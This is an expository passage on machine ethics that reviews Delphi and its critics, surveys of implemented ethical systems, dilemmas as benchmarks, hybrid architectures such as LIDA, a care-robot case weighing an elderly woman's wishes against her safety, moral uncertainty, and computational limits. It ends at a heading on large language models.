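Talat and colleagues published a critical audit, *A Word on Machine Ethics* (2021), within weeks of the demonstration, and a revised version the next year. They focus more on the task itself than on Delphi's silly answers, and argue that any model that issues moral judgements from text is "unsafe at any accuracy".

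The crowdworkers whose judgements make up Delphi's training data were overwhelmingly white and American, wherever the original datasets reported who they were. Many of the situations they judged came from Reddit, especially from a forum where people ask strangers whether they behaved badly. Jiang and colleagues acknowledge that the data reflect some groups' judgements more than others', and report some of the effects. Delphi correctly rated a greeting kiss on the cheek as normal in France and rude in Vietnam, but it also rated eating with the left hand as normal in India, where many people find it offensive.

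The data also mix moral judgements with other kinds of judgement. Delphi returned "it's bad" for drinking soy milk with a soy allergy, which is unwise but hardly immoral. It returned "you shouldn't" both for drinking coffee while pregnant and for drinking coffee as a Mormon, although the first concerns health and the second a religious rule. If it returned "it's bad" for a patient skipping a dose, a nurse couldn't tell whether the answer was medical advice or moral criticism.

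Jiang and colleagues call Delphi a descriptive model because it predicts what people think. Talat and colleagues' central objection is that a user who asks about an act gets an answer such as "it's wrong", which is itself a moral judgement. They conclude that the model is normative whatever its developers intended, meaning that it sets or reinforces standards for what people ought to do.

They add that an average opinion is a poor moral standard. When a crowd guesses the weight of an ox, the average can be close to the truth because the errors cancel out and the ox has a weight that anyone can check. The answer to a moral question can't be checked by measurement. Majorities in parts of Europe, for example, hold hostile views of Roma people, and a model trained on their opinions could learn the hostility too.

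Societies have corrected such views partly through argument. People who opposed slavery or the persecution of gay people gave their reasons and eventually changed the prevailing opinion. Someone who disagrees with Delphi has nobody to argue with, because the crowdworkers never judged the new case and don't control how the model uses their answers, and the developers say that the model's judgements aren't theirs. If software relied on such a judgement to refuse someone a service, that person would have trouble finding out who was responsible.

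Talat and colleagues would prefer machines that help people decide, with safety features that need no moral reasoning. They compare these features to seat belts.

### The team's reply

Jiang and colleagues answer that Delphi predicts judgements and doesn't prescribe a moral truth. They released the Norm Bank without endorsing everything in it, and they write that Delphi "certainly is not ready" to guide people's daily decisions. They also argue that learning from many people's judgements leaves less room for the researchers' own values than choosing a few principles would, though they admit some of their choices were value-laden.

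Delphi's developers answer the charge that morality is too contested to teach to machines by citing evidence from law, anthropology and psychology that societies agree on much of it. That is a fair reply to anyone who thinks people only disagree about morality, but it doesn't answer the objection about the Roma, where the problem is that too many people share the same view.

They reply to that objection by combining crowd judgements with principles. Rawls later held that theory should sometimes override common opinion, and Delphi+ and Delphi-Hybrid are early attempts to do this. Someone has to choose the principles, though. Jiang and colleagues say they used Gert's list to show the method works, without endorsing it, and that other lists would do as well. But a system that people relied on would need a list that someone was willing to defend.

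Talat and colleagues had also complained that computer scientists were attempting ethics almost alone. The 2025 paper credits the philosopher Regina Rini and the moral psychologist Sydney Levine, who were not authors of the 2021 paper. In December 2023, Jiang and Talat gave a joint public talk about their dispute, *On the Outcomes of Scientific Disagreements on Machine Morality*.

### Which objections more data could meet

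More data can fill gaps in what the model has learned. If enough people judged harmless uses of force, the potato error would probably disappear, as it did from the demonstration. More answers to each question would also show where people disagree, which a single verdict cannot.

Data from more countries would help with the narrow sample, but only if the model distinguished between countries. An average of Indian and American views on eating with the left hand would represent neither country's views. The designers would also have to decide whose view applies when an Indian family has an American guest, which they couldn't learn from surveys of either country.

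Whether a predicted moral judgement amounts to advice depends on how the system presents it and what people do with it. Talat and colleagues go too far when they treat every output of such a model as normative regardless of context. A pollster who reports that 70% of a sample disapprove of something isn't disapproving of it herself. Delphi could work the same way if it returned "about 70% of US crowdworkers would call this rude" instead of "it's rude". The user would then know whose opinion it was and how many people disagreed, and could decide what to make of it. But a robot that has to act can't just report opinions. If its designers make it follow the majority, they have made a moral choice that the prediction doesn't justify.

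The team's test of human rights illustrates the difference. If Delphi were meant only to predict opinion, a biased answer would count as correct whenever most people shared the bias. Jiang and colleagues counted it as an error because they measured Delphi against the Universal Declaration of Human Rights. They were right to, but that standard came from outside the crowd's judgements.

No amount of data on what people think can supply such a standard. Taylor Olson argues in *Towards Unifying the Descriptive and Prescriptive for Machine Ethics* that purely empirical systems have to "get lucky with ethical inputs". In a society that accepted slavery, a perfect version of Delphi would have predicted that most people approved of it. Slavery would still have been wrong, even if a larger survey had made the prediction more reliable.

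More data also can't replace the conversation that Talat and colleagues want to protect. A nurse could describe the same decision to Delphi as "letting a patient skip his medicine" or as "respecting a patient's refusal", and Delphi's answer might depend on the wording. A colleague could ask her what the patient had said, or go and talk to the patient.

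## How the systems compare and what surveys of the field found

Delphi is the only one of the seven programs that can take a situation described in plain English. With all seven, people make many of the moral judgments before the program starts, and a person still has to decide how much weight to give the result.

| System | Aspect handled | What people supply | What the program does unaided | Strongest test | Use outside research |
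|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Truth-Teller and SIROCCO | Finding comparable cases | Hand-coded stories and a coded archive | Matches cases and lists shared reasons or precedents | Five ethicists graded Truth-Teller's comparisons; SIROCCO beat other search programs | None reported |
| The Andersons' programs | Adding up pleasure or weighing duties | Options, scores and training verdicts | Adds the scores, or learns a rule and applies it | Four outside ethicists agreed with GenEth on 85% of answers | None for MedEthEx; unclear for the reminder robot |
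| Ethical governor | Blocking forbidden actions | Rules, damage limits and target information | Checks each proposed attack and looks for a permitted way to carry it out | Simulated missions; for the patient-carer version, interviews about filmed sessions | None reported |
| Consequence engine | Predicting physical harm | A map, danger scores and priorities | Simulates possible moves and picks one | 33 robot runs with two stand-ins to save; a proof covering 65,536 combinations of outcomes | None reported |
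| Double-effect programs | Telling harm as a means from harm as a side effect | Actions, causes, utilities and intentions | Checks each condition of the doctrine | Expected verdicts on two trolley cases | None reported |
| Moral Machine voting and kidney exchange | Combining preferences | Voters, features and answers | Learns weights and picks the top-scoring option | Simulated voters for the car; five simulated years of matching for kidneys | None reported |
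| Delphi | Predicting ordinary judgements | 1.7 million training examples and a worded question | Returns a judgement | Crowdworkers accepted 92.8% of 1,000 answers | Public demonstration |

A program marked "None reported" may still have been used. The evidence of non-use is firmer for MedEthEx, which Nallur describes as a proof of concept that its designers never tested on site with users.

### What programmers can implement completely

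Programmers can fully implement a stated procedure if someone has already encoded the situation it runs on. Jeremy makes no arithmetic errors, and a double-effect program checks every condition every time, which most people don't do.

Dennis and Slavkovik point out that HERA and the program by Govindarajulu and Bringsjord both reason in a formal logic, which guarantees that their conclusions follow from whatever people enter. The military governor doesn't use such a logic, so its designers can't claim this guarantee. But valid reasoning from a bad description of a situation still produces a bad verdict. Dennis and Slavkovik therefore name "ethical situation awareness" as a key open area of research. They count the governor's way of gathering evidence about a target as only a step towards it.

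Two of the seven cases fit this pattern less closely. The consequence engine gets people's positions from cameras, so nobody has to encode them. Delphi takes ordinary sentences as input, but nobody stated its procedure for judging them, so nobody can check whether Delphi followed it correctly.

### How typical the seven cases are

Seven cases could give a misleading picture of the field. Tolmeijer and colleagues conducted the most systematic check, searching eight databases for the word "implementation" along with any of several names for machine ethics. They kept 37 of the 706 results, which presumably included some duplicates. They then followed up related work and other papers by the same first authors until they found nothing new that qualified. This brought the total to 49 papers describing 48 machines.

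Some of the surveyed systems were never built, because a paper qualified if it described a system in enough detail for someone to build it. The Utilibot, for example, is a household robot that would choose whatever action had the highest expected utility, and the survey team likens its description to a realistic thought experiment. The team excluded books, theses and purely theoretical work, and when an author had several papers on similar systems, they included only one. They acknowledge that they may have missed important papers. The survey does not cover Delphi, which came out later.

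It isn't an independent check on the seven cases either, because 14 of the 49 papers describe programs from them. The other 35 are more informative, and many follow the same pattern. ETHAN, for example, chooses emergency plans for an uncrewed aircraft when the rules of the air conflict. It ranks harm to people as the most serious concern, followed by harm to animals, to itself and to property, and picks the plan that violates the least serious ones. But each plan has to reach ETHAN with labels that state which concerns it violates. Another system, a home robot, decides whether to obey a request by scoring each possible response on each of Asimov's laws and adding up the scores. It relies on information about the family that people have given it. (Adding the scores also loses Asimov's order of priority, so obedience and self-protection together could outweigh harm to a person.)

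The survey's figures on input support the same conclusion. Only 27% of the systems processed their input automatically. For the rest, a person had to prepare the input first, as the nurse does for MedEthEx.

Almost three quarters of the papers proposed a method for any domain, but a method can be general in this sense without being close to a general moral agent. Jeremy, for example, lets a user enter a choice about a concert or a war, and in either case the user has to work out who will be affected and how much.

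### Why one theory is not one aspect

About half of the papers used a single type of ethical theory, and about a quarter combined at least two. Because of how the survey classifies papers, the first figure does not measure the share of single-aspect systems.

| Type of theory | Entries | Programs from the seven cases |
|---|---|---|
| Rules or duties | 15 | W.D., MedEthEx, EthEl, GenEth, SIROCCO, the patient-carer governor, Moral Machine voting |
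| Consequences | 9 | Jeremy, the consequence engine |
| Particularism | 2 | Truth-Teller |
| Hybrid of theories | 12 | The military governor, both double-effect programs |
| Left to the user | 4 | None |
| Ambiguous | 8 | None |

The entries add up to 50 because one paper describes both Jeremy and W.D. None of the systems used virtue ethics alone.

MedEthEx uses one type of theory but weighs three duties. The double-effect programs combine two types, because they check both intentions and net benefit, but they answer only one question about an action that someone else has described. A system for driverless cars in the same survey draws on three theories but only controls driving. Rules and numerical penalties constrain how the car drives, and ideas from virtue ethics give a traffic violation a smaller penalty for an ambulance than for a taxi.

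Truth-Teller and SIROCCO are also in different rows, although McLaren worked on both and both find comparable cases. The team found that classifying by theory is partly a matter of judgement when it sent a draft to 45 researchers whose systems it had classified. Of the 18 who replied, 12 proposed changes or extra citations, mostly minor. The team changed six features across four papers.

Nobody has counted single-aspect systems directly. The best available substitute is the figure for input, which at least shows how often people had to do the first steps of the decision.

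### How many systems anyone had tested

Over half of the papers in Tolmeijer and colleagues' survey had no evaluation or only an informal one, such as a few worked examples or a statement that the results looked reasonable. The rest used either tests against an outside standard or formal proofs, in about equal numbers. Researchers rarely shared their code, so others would have had trouble repeating even the good tests.

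The systems were also hard to use. Only about one in five had a user interface, and fewer than 17% let the user give feedback. A nurse who thought a program had given her bad advice usually could not have corrected it.

Zhong, Song and colleagues (2025), in *Computational Machine Ethics*, found a similar shortage of evaluation. Nearly half of the top-down papers they examined had no evaluation, while most of the bottom-up papers had one. They suggest that many top-down proposals were never complete enough to run.

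The two surveys' figures don't show whether testing improved between 2020 and 2025. Tolmeijer and colleagues counted every kind of system and put worked examples in the same group as no evaluation. Zhong and colleagues' 50% covers only top-down papers, and they don't count a worked example as an evaluation. They also focused on single agents and aimed for a representative overview, not an exhaustive one, so their percentages describe only the papers they chose.

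The better record of bottom-up systems is less impressive than it looks. Anyone who trains a program on labelled judgements can hold some back to test it, as Delphi's developers did, but a team that writes down a moral principle has no ready-made test. The test also usually measures how well the program predicts the people who supplied the labels. Even if every paper included one, researchers could still know little about whether their systems acted well.

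Nallur's survey is more favourable on one point. Of the ten systems he compared, six had downloadable code and three had been tested in user studies. But he chose systems to show the breadth of theories and techniques, so six out of ten isn't an estimate for the field. He also lists HERA as evaluated with users and in simulations, whereas Tolmeijer and colleagues record no evaluation for it. Both surveys date from 2020 and cite HERA's 2017 work, but they may rely on different papers about it or different definitions of evaluation. Either would be a reason to treat all these percentages as rough.

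By 2025 the field had grown well beyond the few experiments that Wallach described in 2009, but Zhong and colleagues still found no generally accepted way to evaluate its systems.

### Why the scores cannot be ranked

GenEth's 85% and Delphi's 92.8% measure different things. GenEth's ethicists answered the questions themselves, while Delphi's crowdworkers only judged whether its answers were plausible. Delphi's test is easier to pass, because a person may accept an answer she wouldn't have given. The questions also differed, since GenEth's came from specialised fields and many of Delphi's concerned everyday behaviour.

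The other results are even harder to compare. The consequence engine saved at least one stand-in in 19 of 33 runs, and Truth-Teller's short essays scored 6.3 out of 10 for reasonableness. Nobody could say which system is better from a count of rescues and an essay grade.

Different tests of the same system can give very different results. Dennis and Slavkovik report that model checking and robot experiments on the consequence engine gave widely differing chances of a rescue, largely because the modelled grid was so unlike the arena.

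Giving every program the same problem wouldn't help much in comparing them. SIROCCO couldn't represent the patient who pushes his tablets away, because its vocabulary covers engineering. The consequence engine would detect no danger, because it checks for people near a hole. MedEthEx could handle the case, but its result would depend partly on how the nurse scored the refusal. Delphi would return an answer to whatever sentence the nurse typed. A low score could mean that a program reasoned badly, that it was built for something else, or that someone described the case poorly.

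Programs that do the same job can be given the same test. Zhong and colleagues mention a study that ran three ethical algorithms in the same ten simulated situations, though it mainly compared their speed. They also describe Ethical Smart Grid, a simulator in which learning programs act for the inhabitants of an electricity network and have to take into account, for instance, whether everyone gets a fair share of comfort. Researchers could use it to compare learning methods under the same conditions. Few researchers had adopted such tools by the time of the survey.

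The harder problem is deciding what counts as a correct answer. Whether a photograph shows a giraffe is a matter of fact, as Tolmeijer and colleagues observe, but philosophers disagree about whether objective moral facts exist. The obvious substitutes all have weaknesses: public opinion can be wrong, as Delphi's critics stressed; experts disagree on fundamental questions; and the law permits most lies.

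Tolmeijer and colleagues still think evaluation is possible. In most everyday work, people and experts largely agree on what decent behaviour requires, and dilemmas like the trolley problem are rare. They recommend that experts in each field collect typical cases and the answers they agree on. This would improve evaluation, since a care robot that fails on agreed cases shouldn't be on a ward. But a program could pass all of these cases and still do badly on refused treatment, where GenEth's ethicists disagreed most.

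### Whether moral dilemmas can serve as benchmarks

Researchers have no agreed test for ethical machines, so they have often used dilemmas, which Nallur calls the most popular way to evaluate them. His list of dilemmas includes the trolley problem and the "burning room", where a robot must decide whether to risk destruction to fetch an object when it doesn't know how much the owner values it.

LaCroix (2022), in *Moral Dilemmas for Moral Machines*, argues that using moral dilemmas as benchmarks is a category mistake. A benchmark consists of a set of data and a way to measure performance on it. If a program labels 85% of a standard set of photographs correctly, the score measures its accuracy because the photographs have correct labels. When researchers use the Moral Machine answers as a benchmark, the data are people's choices, so the score measures how closely a program agrees with those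 choices. Researchers then present that agreement as a measure of how ethical the program is.

LaCroix thinks the mistake comes from misunderstanding what dilemmas are for. Philippa Foot introduced the trolley problem in a 1967 discussion of abortion and double effect, partly because people have fewer settled opinions about trolleys than about abortion. Philosophers vary such a case until their intuitions change, then look for the feature that made the difference. They might conclude that if you think it is permissible to throw the switch but not to push the man, a particular principle may explain why. LaCroix thinks the dilemma was never meant to have a right answer that a machine could match.

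He worries most that if the field accepted trolley problems as a test, a manufacturer could advertise a car as ethical because its choices resembled the average survey response.

The claim that dilemmas have no right answers is too strong. Many philosophers think it is wrong to push the man off the bridge and that anyone who disagrees is mistaken. A question can be hard, and useful for exploring intuitions, and still have an answer. But LaCroix's argument doesn't depend on dilemmas having no right answers. As long as people disagree about the answer, nobody can use it as a neutral standard the way programmers use the label on a photograph.

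LaCroix accepts that if there are no objective moral facts, agreement with people is the best measure available, but his objection is that researchers often think they are measuring one thing when they are measuring another. The objection would not apply to a developer who reported only that her program agreed with 80% of survey responses.

Nallur had already argued in 2020 that engineers need some objective check and will keep using dilemmas until somebody proposes an alternative. This explains the practice better than it defends it, because a bad test doesn't provide evidence, even when no good one is available.

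Dilemmas can test whether a program follows the theory its designers say it follows. LaCroix comes close to allowing this when he notes that dilemmas could validate a program if we had established which moral theory was correct, but we can test whether a program follows a theory without knowing whether the theory is correct. In the bridge case, the doctrine of double effect forbids pushing the man. If Govindarajulu and Bringsjord's program had permitted it, they would have known that something was wrong with the program or its description of the case, whether or not the doctrine is true. A program that gives the doctrine's answer has passed a fair test of implementation. Its designers can then say that it applied the doctrine correctly to that case, which is a weaker claim than saying that it behaves ethically.

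Even this kind of test covers only the later steps of a decision, because a trolley problem specifies who is in danger and the agent's two options.

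## Why combining single-aspect programs has not produced a general moral agent

Researchers have designed several systems that combine single-aspect programs, and some have run, but none comes close to a general moral agent. Combining the programs is an obvious proposal because each of the seven leaves out steps that another covers. On the nurse's ward, for example, a simulator could predict the effects of a missed dose, a program like MedEthEx could weigh the duties, and a governor could block any action the hospital forbids.

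### LIDA and the argument between codelets

In *A Conceptual and Computational Model of Moral Decision Making*, Wallach, Franklin and Allen (2010) took a general model of human thinking and worked out how it could make moral decisions, instead of joining moral programs together. The model, LIDA, comes from the computer scientist Stan Franklin's group at the University of Memphis and follows a theory by the neuropsychologist Bernard Baars. In Baars's theory, many specialised processes run in the mind at once. Groups of them compete for attention, and the winning group sends its information to all the other processes, which helps the agent choose what to do.

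LIDA repeats a cycle of sensing, attending and acting, perhaps five to ten times a second. Most choices take one cycle, but a dilemma takes many, and LIDA represents it as an argument between small pieces of code called codelets. An example of a dilemma is an employee being tempted to copy her company's expensive photo-editing software onto her home computer.

1. A proposer codelet brings the idea of copying the software to attention, which starts a timer.
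2. The model associates copying with stealing, so the proposal retrieves the rule against stealing from memory. An objector codelet brings the rule to attention, which stops and resets the timer.
3. A supporter codelet brings up the point that she would use the software mostly for work, and the timer starts again.
4. The argument ends when a proposal has gone unopposed until the timer runs out.

To keep the argument from going on forever, the timer allows a little less time at each restart, and a codelet grows weaker each time it wins attention. If the same rule keeps coming up in similar cases, it can become a habit. The model then links unlicensed copying with bad feelings, and the proposal no longer arises.

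This procedure settles conflicts largely by strength and timing. A strong proposal will outlast a weak objection regardless of their content, and a deadline can force a decision while good objections remain. People may decide this way too, but that doesn't make the decision right. Wallach and colleagues accept that LIDA is "morally neutral" and could act on strong impulses without considering anyone else's needs.

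Most of the moral machinery existed only as a design when they published the paper.

| Part | State in 2010 |
|---|---|
| IDA, an earlier program that found new postings for US sailors | Running |
| LIDA's general architecture | Partly running |
| Learning what to pay attention to | Not yet designed |
| Codelets that detect morally relevant information | Not yet designed |
| Monitoring and revising its own reasoning | Not implemented |
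| Representing other people's beliefs and intentions | Absent |

Even a finished LIDA would have been a plan for building agents rather than a single general agent. Each version needs its own sensors, motivations and possible actions for its job.

### Systems that rank theories or bend rules

The combined systems that have run are simpler, and many of them rank one theory above another. The military governor ranks its prohibitions above minimising damage, and the double-effect programs rank their ban on harmful means above total benefit. Both ran only on simulated or described cases.

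The philosopher Jakob Stenseke observes in *On the Computational Complexity of Ethics* (2023) that rules play a narrow part in almost all such hybrids. They usually save time by replacing a long calculation, or exclude a few bad actions in advance, which captures little of Kant's or Ross's theory. Actions are otherwise evaluated only by their outcomes.

A fixed ranking is easy to program and check, but it makes the program follow the top theory even when little is at stake under that theory. The smart home that wouldn't wake a sleeping family during a fire had this problem. The governor for an assisted-living robot, which its designers tested in simulation, is more flexible because it can make an exception to a rule when its stored expert knowledge suggests one.

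Letting a robot bend rules avoids the worst results of ranking them rigidly, but the robot then has to recognise exceptions. It can do so only if its stored cases include a similar one and its description of the new situation includes the feature that makes it an exception.

### Noticing what matters in an open situation

Baum and Slavkovik give an example in which many features matter at once. A program that moderates social media has to decide whether to remove a post containing "Napalm Girl", the famous photograph from the Vietnam War. The picture shows a naked child, but it is also a historical record of the horror of war. Phan Thi Kim Phúc, the child in the picture, is still alive and may have her own view about who sees it.

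Suppose engineers combined a module that detects nudity with one that protects private individuals. Even if both modules worked perfectly, the combined system would remove a historically important photograph of a naked private individual, because nobody had built a module for historical importance.

Wallach and colleagues give a good reply when they argue that people make many moral decisions with the same general abilities they use for everything else, so a machine may not need a special moral sense. Engineers could also keep adding codelets to LIDA, each sensitive to another relevant feature, without redesigning the rest. And any combined system has an advantage over its parts, because it misses a feature only if every module does.

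Adding detectors helps, but each one covers only a feature that somebody thought of. Wallach and colleagues suggest starting with detectors that read people's faces and voices. These detectors might find nothing unusual about a patient who calmly pushes his tablets across a tray.

A detector also needs something definite to detect. Stenseke imagines a toaster whose sensors register whether the toast is underdone, done or burnt. For this machine, "this toast is bad" could simply refer to one of those states. But "humiliating" and "generous" describe an act and judge it at the same time, and philosophers disagree about whether anyone can separate the two parts. A module that forbids humiliating patients has no equivalent of burnt toast to look for. (Language models can at least use such words in context, which is a reason to consider them separately.)

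### When a duty module and a harm module disagree

Even if a system noticed everything relevant, its modules could still disagree. Misselhorn (2022), in *Artificial Moral Agents*, lists decisions that a care robot might face in an elderly woman's home, such as how insistently to remind her about medicine and when to alert relatives or a medical service. These decisions require weighing her independence and privacy against her health and her family's worries.

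Suppose Ruth, who is 84 and lives with such a robot, falls in the kitchen. She gets up, says she is fine and tells the robot not to tell anyone. She takes blood thinners, so there is a small chance of dangerous bleeding that she can't feel yet. The robot has a duty module, which scores how far each option departs from her wishes, and a harm module, which scores the risk each option poses to her health, with zero as the best score.

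| Option | Duty module | Harm module |
|---|---|---|
| Say nothing | 0 | −6 |
| Ask her again every hour | −1 | −3 |
| Call her doctor | −4 | −1 |

The modules rank the options in opposite orders. Both work as designed, but neither specifies how much weight the other should get. The designers need a rule for settling the conflict, and many exist.

| Tie-break rule | What the robot does | What the rule assumes |
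|---|---|---|
| Duty first | Says nothing | No risk to her health justifies overriding her |
| Harm first | Calls the doctor | Her wishes matter only between equally safe options |
| Add the scores | Asks again (−4, against −6 and −5) | The two scales measure losses of equal importance |
| Add the scores, with duty counting four times | Says nothing (−6, against −7 and −17) | Her wishes matter much more than the risk |
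| Add the scores, with duty counting half | Calls the doctor (−3, against −6 and −3.5) | The risk matters more than her wishes |
| Follow the module whose scores vary more | Calls the doctor | A wider range of scores means a stronger claim |
| Toss a coin between the modules' favourites | Says nothing or calls the doctor | Both claims are equally strong |
| Ask a person | Depends on who it is | That person has the authority to decide |

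Choosing any rule in the table means taking a moral position, even when the rule looks like a technicality. Following the module with the more varied scores is less neutral than it sounds, because the designers could reverse the result by having the duty module score from 0 to −8 instead. Ruth would only repeat the answer she has already given, and asking her son would break her confidence before anyone has decided whether to break it.

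Designers can reply that people also settle such conflicts without an agreed master principle. A clinic can write a protocol for falls, and a program could learn one from ethicists' verdicts, as MedEthEx did for patients who refuse treatment. This is a good answer for Ruth's fall, because the designers know about the conflict in advance and can consult the right people.

Deciding in advance how to settle conflicts between modules is less useful for a general moral agent, which would also need to settle conflicts nobody foresaw. Ten modules form 45 pairs that can conflict, and one setting per pair might not be enough, just as no fixed weights could reproduce MedEthEx's training verdicts.

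### Treating the conflict as moral uncertainty

Another approach is to treat each module as a theory that may or may not be correct. A person can be unsure whether Ruth's wishes or her safety should come first, just as she can be unsure whether Ruth is bleeding. Baum and Slavkovik cite work by the philosophers William MacAskill, Krister Bykvist and Toby Ord on deciding under moral uncertainty. The best-known method borrows the idea of expected value:

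expected value of an option = sum over all theories of (confidence in the theory × the value it gives the option)

If the robot is 50% confident in each module, saying nothing is worth 0.5 × 0 + 0.5 × (−6) = −3. The same calculation for each option gives these results:

| Confidence in the duty module | Say nothing | Ask again | Call the doctor | Choice |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 80% | −1.2 | −1.4 | −3.4 | Say nothing |
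| 50% | −3 | −2 | −2.5 | Ask again |
| 30% | −4.2 | −2.4 | −1.9 | Call the doctor |

The arithmetic is the same as adding weighted scores, but the weights now represent how likely each theory is to be right, so an argument or a convincing example could be a reason to change them. The method also often favours a compromise when neither theory is clearly more likely to be right. A considerate person who wasn't sure what to do might well ask Ruth again.

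Someone still has to supply the confidence levels. HERA's robot adjusted its confidence levels by watching what people praised and condemned, but the results reflected only those people's opinions. Someone also has to decide how a loss under one theory compares with a loss under another. The duty module contains no justification for treating breaking a confidence (−4) as less serious than the risk of leaving Ruth alone (−6).

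Some theories don't fit on such a scale. If a theory absolutely forbids revealing a secret, its natural score for calling the doctor is minus infinity. Even 1% confidence in that theory would then rule out the call, whatever the danger. Designers could avoid this by having the robot follow only the theory it has most confidence in. But a robot 51% confident in the duty module would then keep Ruth's secret even if she was almost certain to die.

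Choosing between these methods is therefore also a moral choice. Every other rule relies on such a choice too, so the uncertainty approach is no worse in this respect, and it at least requires the designers to state how sure they are.

### The cost of finding the best plan

Joining modules can take little computing power. A robot that scores ten options with each of three modules and adds up the scores needs only 30 evaluations. The number rises sharply when the robot has to consider combinations of actions, because the value of a combination may differ from the sum of its parts, as when two drugs that each help a patient harm him if taken together.

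The published version of Stenseke's paper (2024) states the problem precisely. The input is a set of *n* possible actions and a function that gives the moral value of every plan. A plan is any selection of one or more of the actions, with no action used twice. The output is the plan with the highest value. The number of plans is

2ⁿ − 1

if the order of the actions makes no difference. If it does, the number grows even faster, roughly in proportion to *n*! (*n* × (*n* − 1) × … × 1).

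| Possible actions | Plans if order makes no difference | Plans if order matters |
|---|---|---|
| 4 | 15 | 64 |
| 10 | 1,023 | 9,864,100 |
| 20 | 1,048,575 | About 6.6 quintillion |

A computer that evaluated a billion plans a second would need about 210 years for the last entry. No exact method avoids this growth, because any plan the computer skipped might be the best. The result also assumes the computer can look up the value of any plan in one step. A real robot would have to predict what each plan would do, and people might move or change their minds while it was calculating.

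Stenseke concludes that perfect moral machines are impossible. That seems right if "perfect" means always finding the best plan, but nobody needs such a machine, and people don't examine every plan either. Stenseke acknowledges that a problem with few options can still be manageable. For example, four actions give at most 64 plans.

Designers can also settle for a plan that is good enough, but they have to decide what counts as good enough. Stenseke imagines a dilemma in which the best solution has a moral value of 100 and the best that a quick method can find has a value of 50. Whether 50 is acceptable depends on whether the shortfall means, for example, that a patient waits longer or that someone dies.

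Rules offer another shortcut. A robot that always calls an ambulance when someone stops breathing doesn't need to compare thousands of plans, but it has to recognise when the rule doesn't fit. The philosopher R. M. Hare described this as a problem of when to think like a "prole", who relies on moral intuition, and when to think like an "archangel", who reflects critically. A robot that must act quickly has little time to decide which way to think.

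The need for computing power is probably the least serious of the four obstacles for a robot like Ruth's. It has three options and two modules, and a faster processor wouldn't help it decide.

### Revising the system's own standards

A nurse may conclude after some years that her ward pressures patients too much. LIDA's design includes a seemingly similar way of learning from experience. When the agent acts, a codelet compares the result with the agent's prediction, and any difference makes the agent more or less likely to repeat the action.

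But a robot can correctly predict the result of an action and still act badly. Suppose Ruth's robot predicts that a sixth reminder will get her to take her tablet, and it does. Comparing the prediction with the result gives the robot no reason to stop nagging her. Its designers could make it predict moral results too, such as whether she will feel respected, but they would have to define those results first, and the comparison can't show that a definition is wrong. Wallach and colleagues recognise that people also re-examine the criteria they use, but leave that ability for later work.

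Ronald Arkin's design for military robots includes a component called the ethical adaptor. As Formosa and Ryan explain in *Making Moral Machines*, it can revise the robot's constraints in response to the results of its actions, but only by making them stricter. This is a sensible safeguard for a weapon, because wrongly holding fire is usually safer than wrongly firing. The same safeguard wouldn't work for Ruth's robot, because becoming stricter about risk would make it override her more often, and becoming stricter about her wishes would make it leave her in danger more often.

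People have no outside standard either. They revise some of their moral beliefs in light of others, and a program could search for inconsistent verdicts. GenEth already does this, but it leaves ethicists to resolve the contradictions it finds, which is the hard part of revision.

It may also be better to leave revision to people. Few hospitals would want a robot that could decide for itself that refusals matter less than its designers thought. This restriction is reasonable, but it means deliberately building something less than a general moral agent.

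### A separate dispute about what counts as a moral agent

All four obstacles would remain even if robots were conscious. A conscious robot could overlook the patient's tray, as a distracted nurse could, and it would still need a way to choose between Ruth's wishes and her safety. A machine that overcame every obstacle might still not be a moral agent on Himma's account, because he requires consciousness. Stenseke complains that debates about capacities such as consciousness and free will give designers almost no practical help.

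Part of the philosophical dispute is whether a machine can act for a reason. Misselhorn sets out the standard theory, which goes back to David Hume, that a reason combines a belief with an attitude in favour of something, usually a desire. For example, you might go to the library because you want to read *Anna Karenina* and believe the library has a copy. A moral reason could combine the view that it is good to increase pleasure with the belief that a donation would do so.

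Donald Davidson argued that only beings with complex language can have beliefs and desires. Other philosophers allow that animals have them, which makes it easier to imagine that machines could too. On a view often credited to Daniel Dennett, we can attribute beliefs and desires to anything whose behaviour we can predict better by doing so. We could then say that a chess computer wants to win, because assuming this helps us predict its moves, and that Winfield's e-puck wants to keep the other robot out of the hole.

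Luciano Floridi and J. W. Sanders (2004) define an artificial agent without reference to beliefs or feelings. According to Formosa and Ryan, the definition requires interactivity, autonomy and adaptability. An interactive system affects its surroundings and responds to them. An autonomous system acts without someone directing it at the time. Misselhorn associates adaptability with a system's ability to learn or change how it operates. The e-puck interacts with other robots and steers itself, but it never changes its own rules, so it would not meet the adaptability criterion.

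Formosa and Ryan apply a more generous test. They imagine a car that can't avoid a crash, so it counts the pedestrians in each lane and swerves into the lane with fewer, because its designers programmed it to maximise happiness. They think this crude utilitarian car would be an artificial moral agent, though only for one kind of problem, and that engineers could probably build a very simple version now. They think a general-purpose agent, which could handle almost any moral situation, including ones nobody designed it for, is much further off.

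By their definition, researchers in machine ethics may already have built some narrow moral agents, but they haven't built a general one. If the car kills a pedestrian, calling it an agent may lead people to ask why it chose that lane when they should be asking who decided that only the number of victims mattered.

### Whether anyone should build such machines

Aimee van Wynsberghe and Scott Robbins (2019) think that machine ethicists haven't justified building moral machines. They write that the motives for doing so "do not withstand closer inspection". Formosa and Ryan interpret van Wynsberghe and Robbins's emphasis on safety as a proposal to build only machines that are safe and reliable, without any moral reasoning.

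One argument against the project is that nobody can define ethics in a form a computer can use. Formosa and Ryan answer that nobody can fully define expert play in Go either, yet programs have become experts at it. The comparison shows that a machine can learn a skill without a complete definition. But Go's rules determine who has won, so a program can play itself millions of times and learn which moves work. Ruth's robot can't learn in that way whether it was right to call her doctor.

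Another argument is that people disagree about ethics. Formosa and Ryan reply that people also agree on a great deal, such as that it is wrong to kill people for fun, and broadly agree on the laws of war and the principles of medical ethics. This is a good answer to the claim that disagreement makes all moral programming arbitrary. But it doesn't settle Ruth's case, since people can agree that the robot should respect her wishes and protect her from harm, yet disagree about which matters more after a fall.

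A third objection is that people want robots as servants, and keeping moral agents in servitude would be wrong. Formosa and Ryan see no such problem with simple machines like their utilitarian car, which lack any important moral status. If engineers built robots with consciousness and free will, people would have a duty not to mistreat them. Formosa and Ryan don't think that duty is a reason never to build such robots, just as the wrongness of enslaving children isn't a reason never to have any.

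Formosa and Ryan conclude that the debate should move from whether to build artificial moral agents to which kinds are appropriate in which settings. For Ruth's robot, the alternatives are similar. A robot built only for safety still has to either call someone after a fall or stay silent, so its designers can't avoid the choice by leaving out the duty module. But they could let Ruth decide, when she first gets the robot, whom it should call if she falls and whether it should call even if she objects at the time.

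## Whether large language models escape the single-aspect limit

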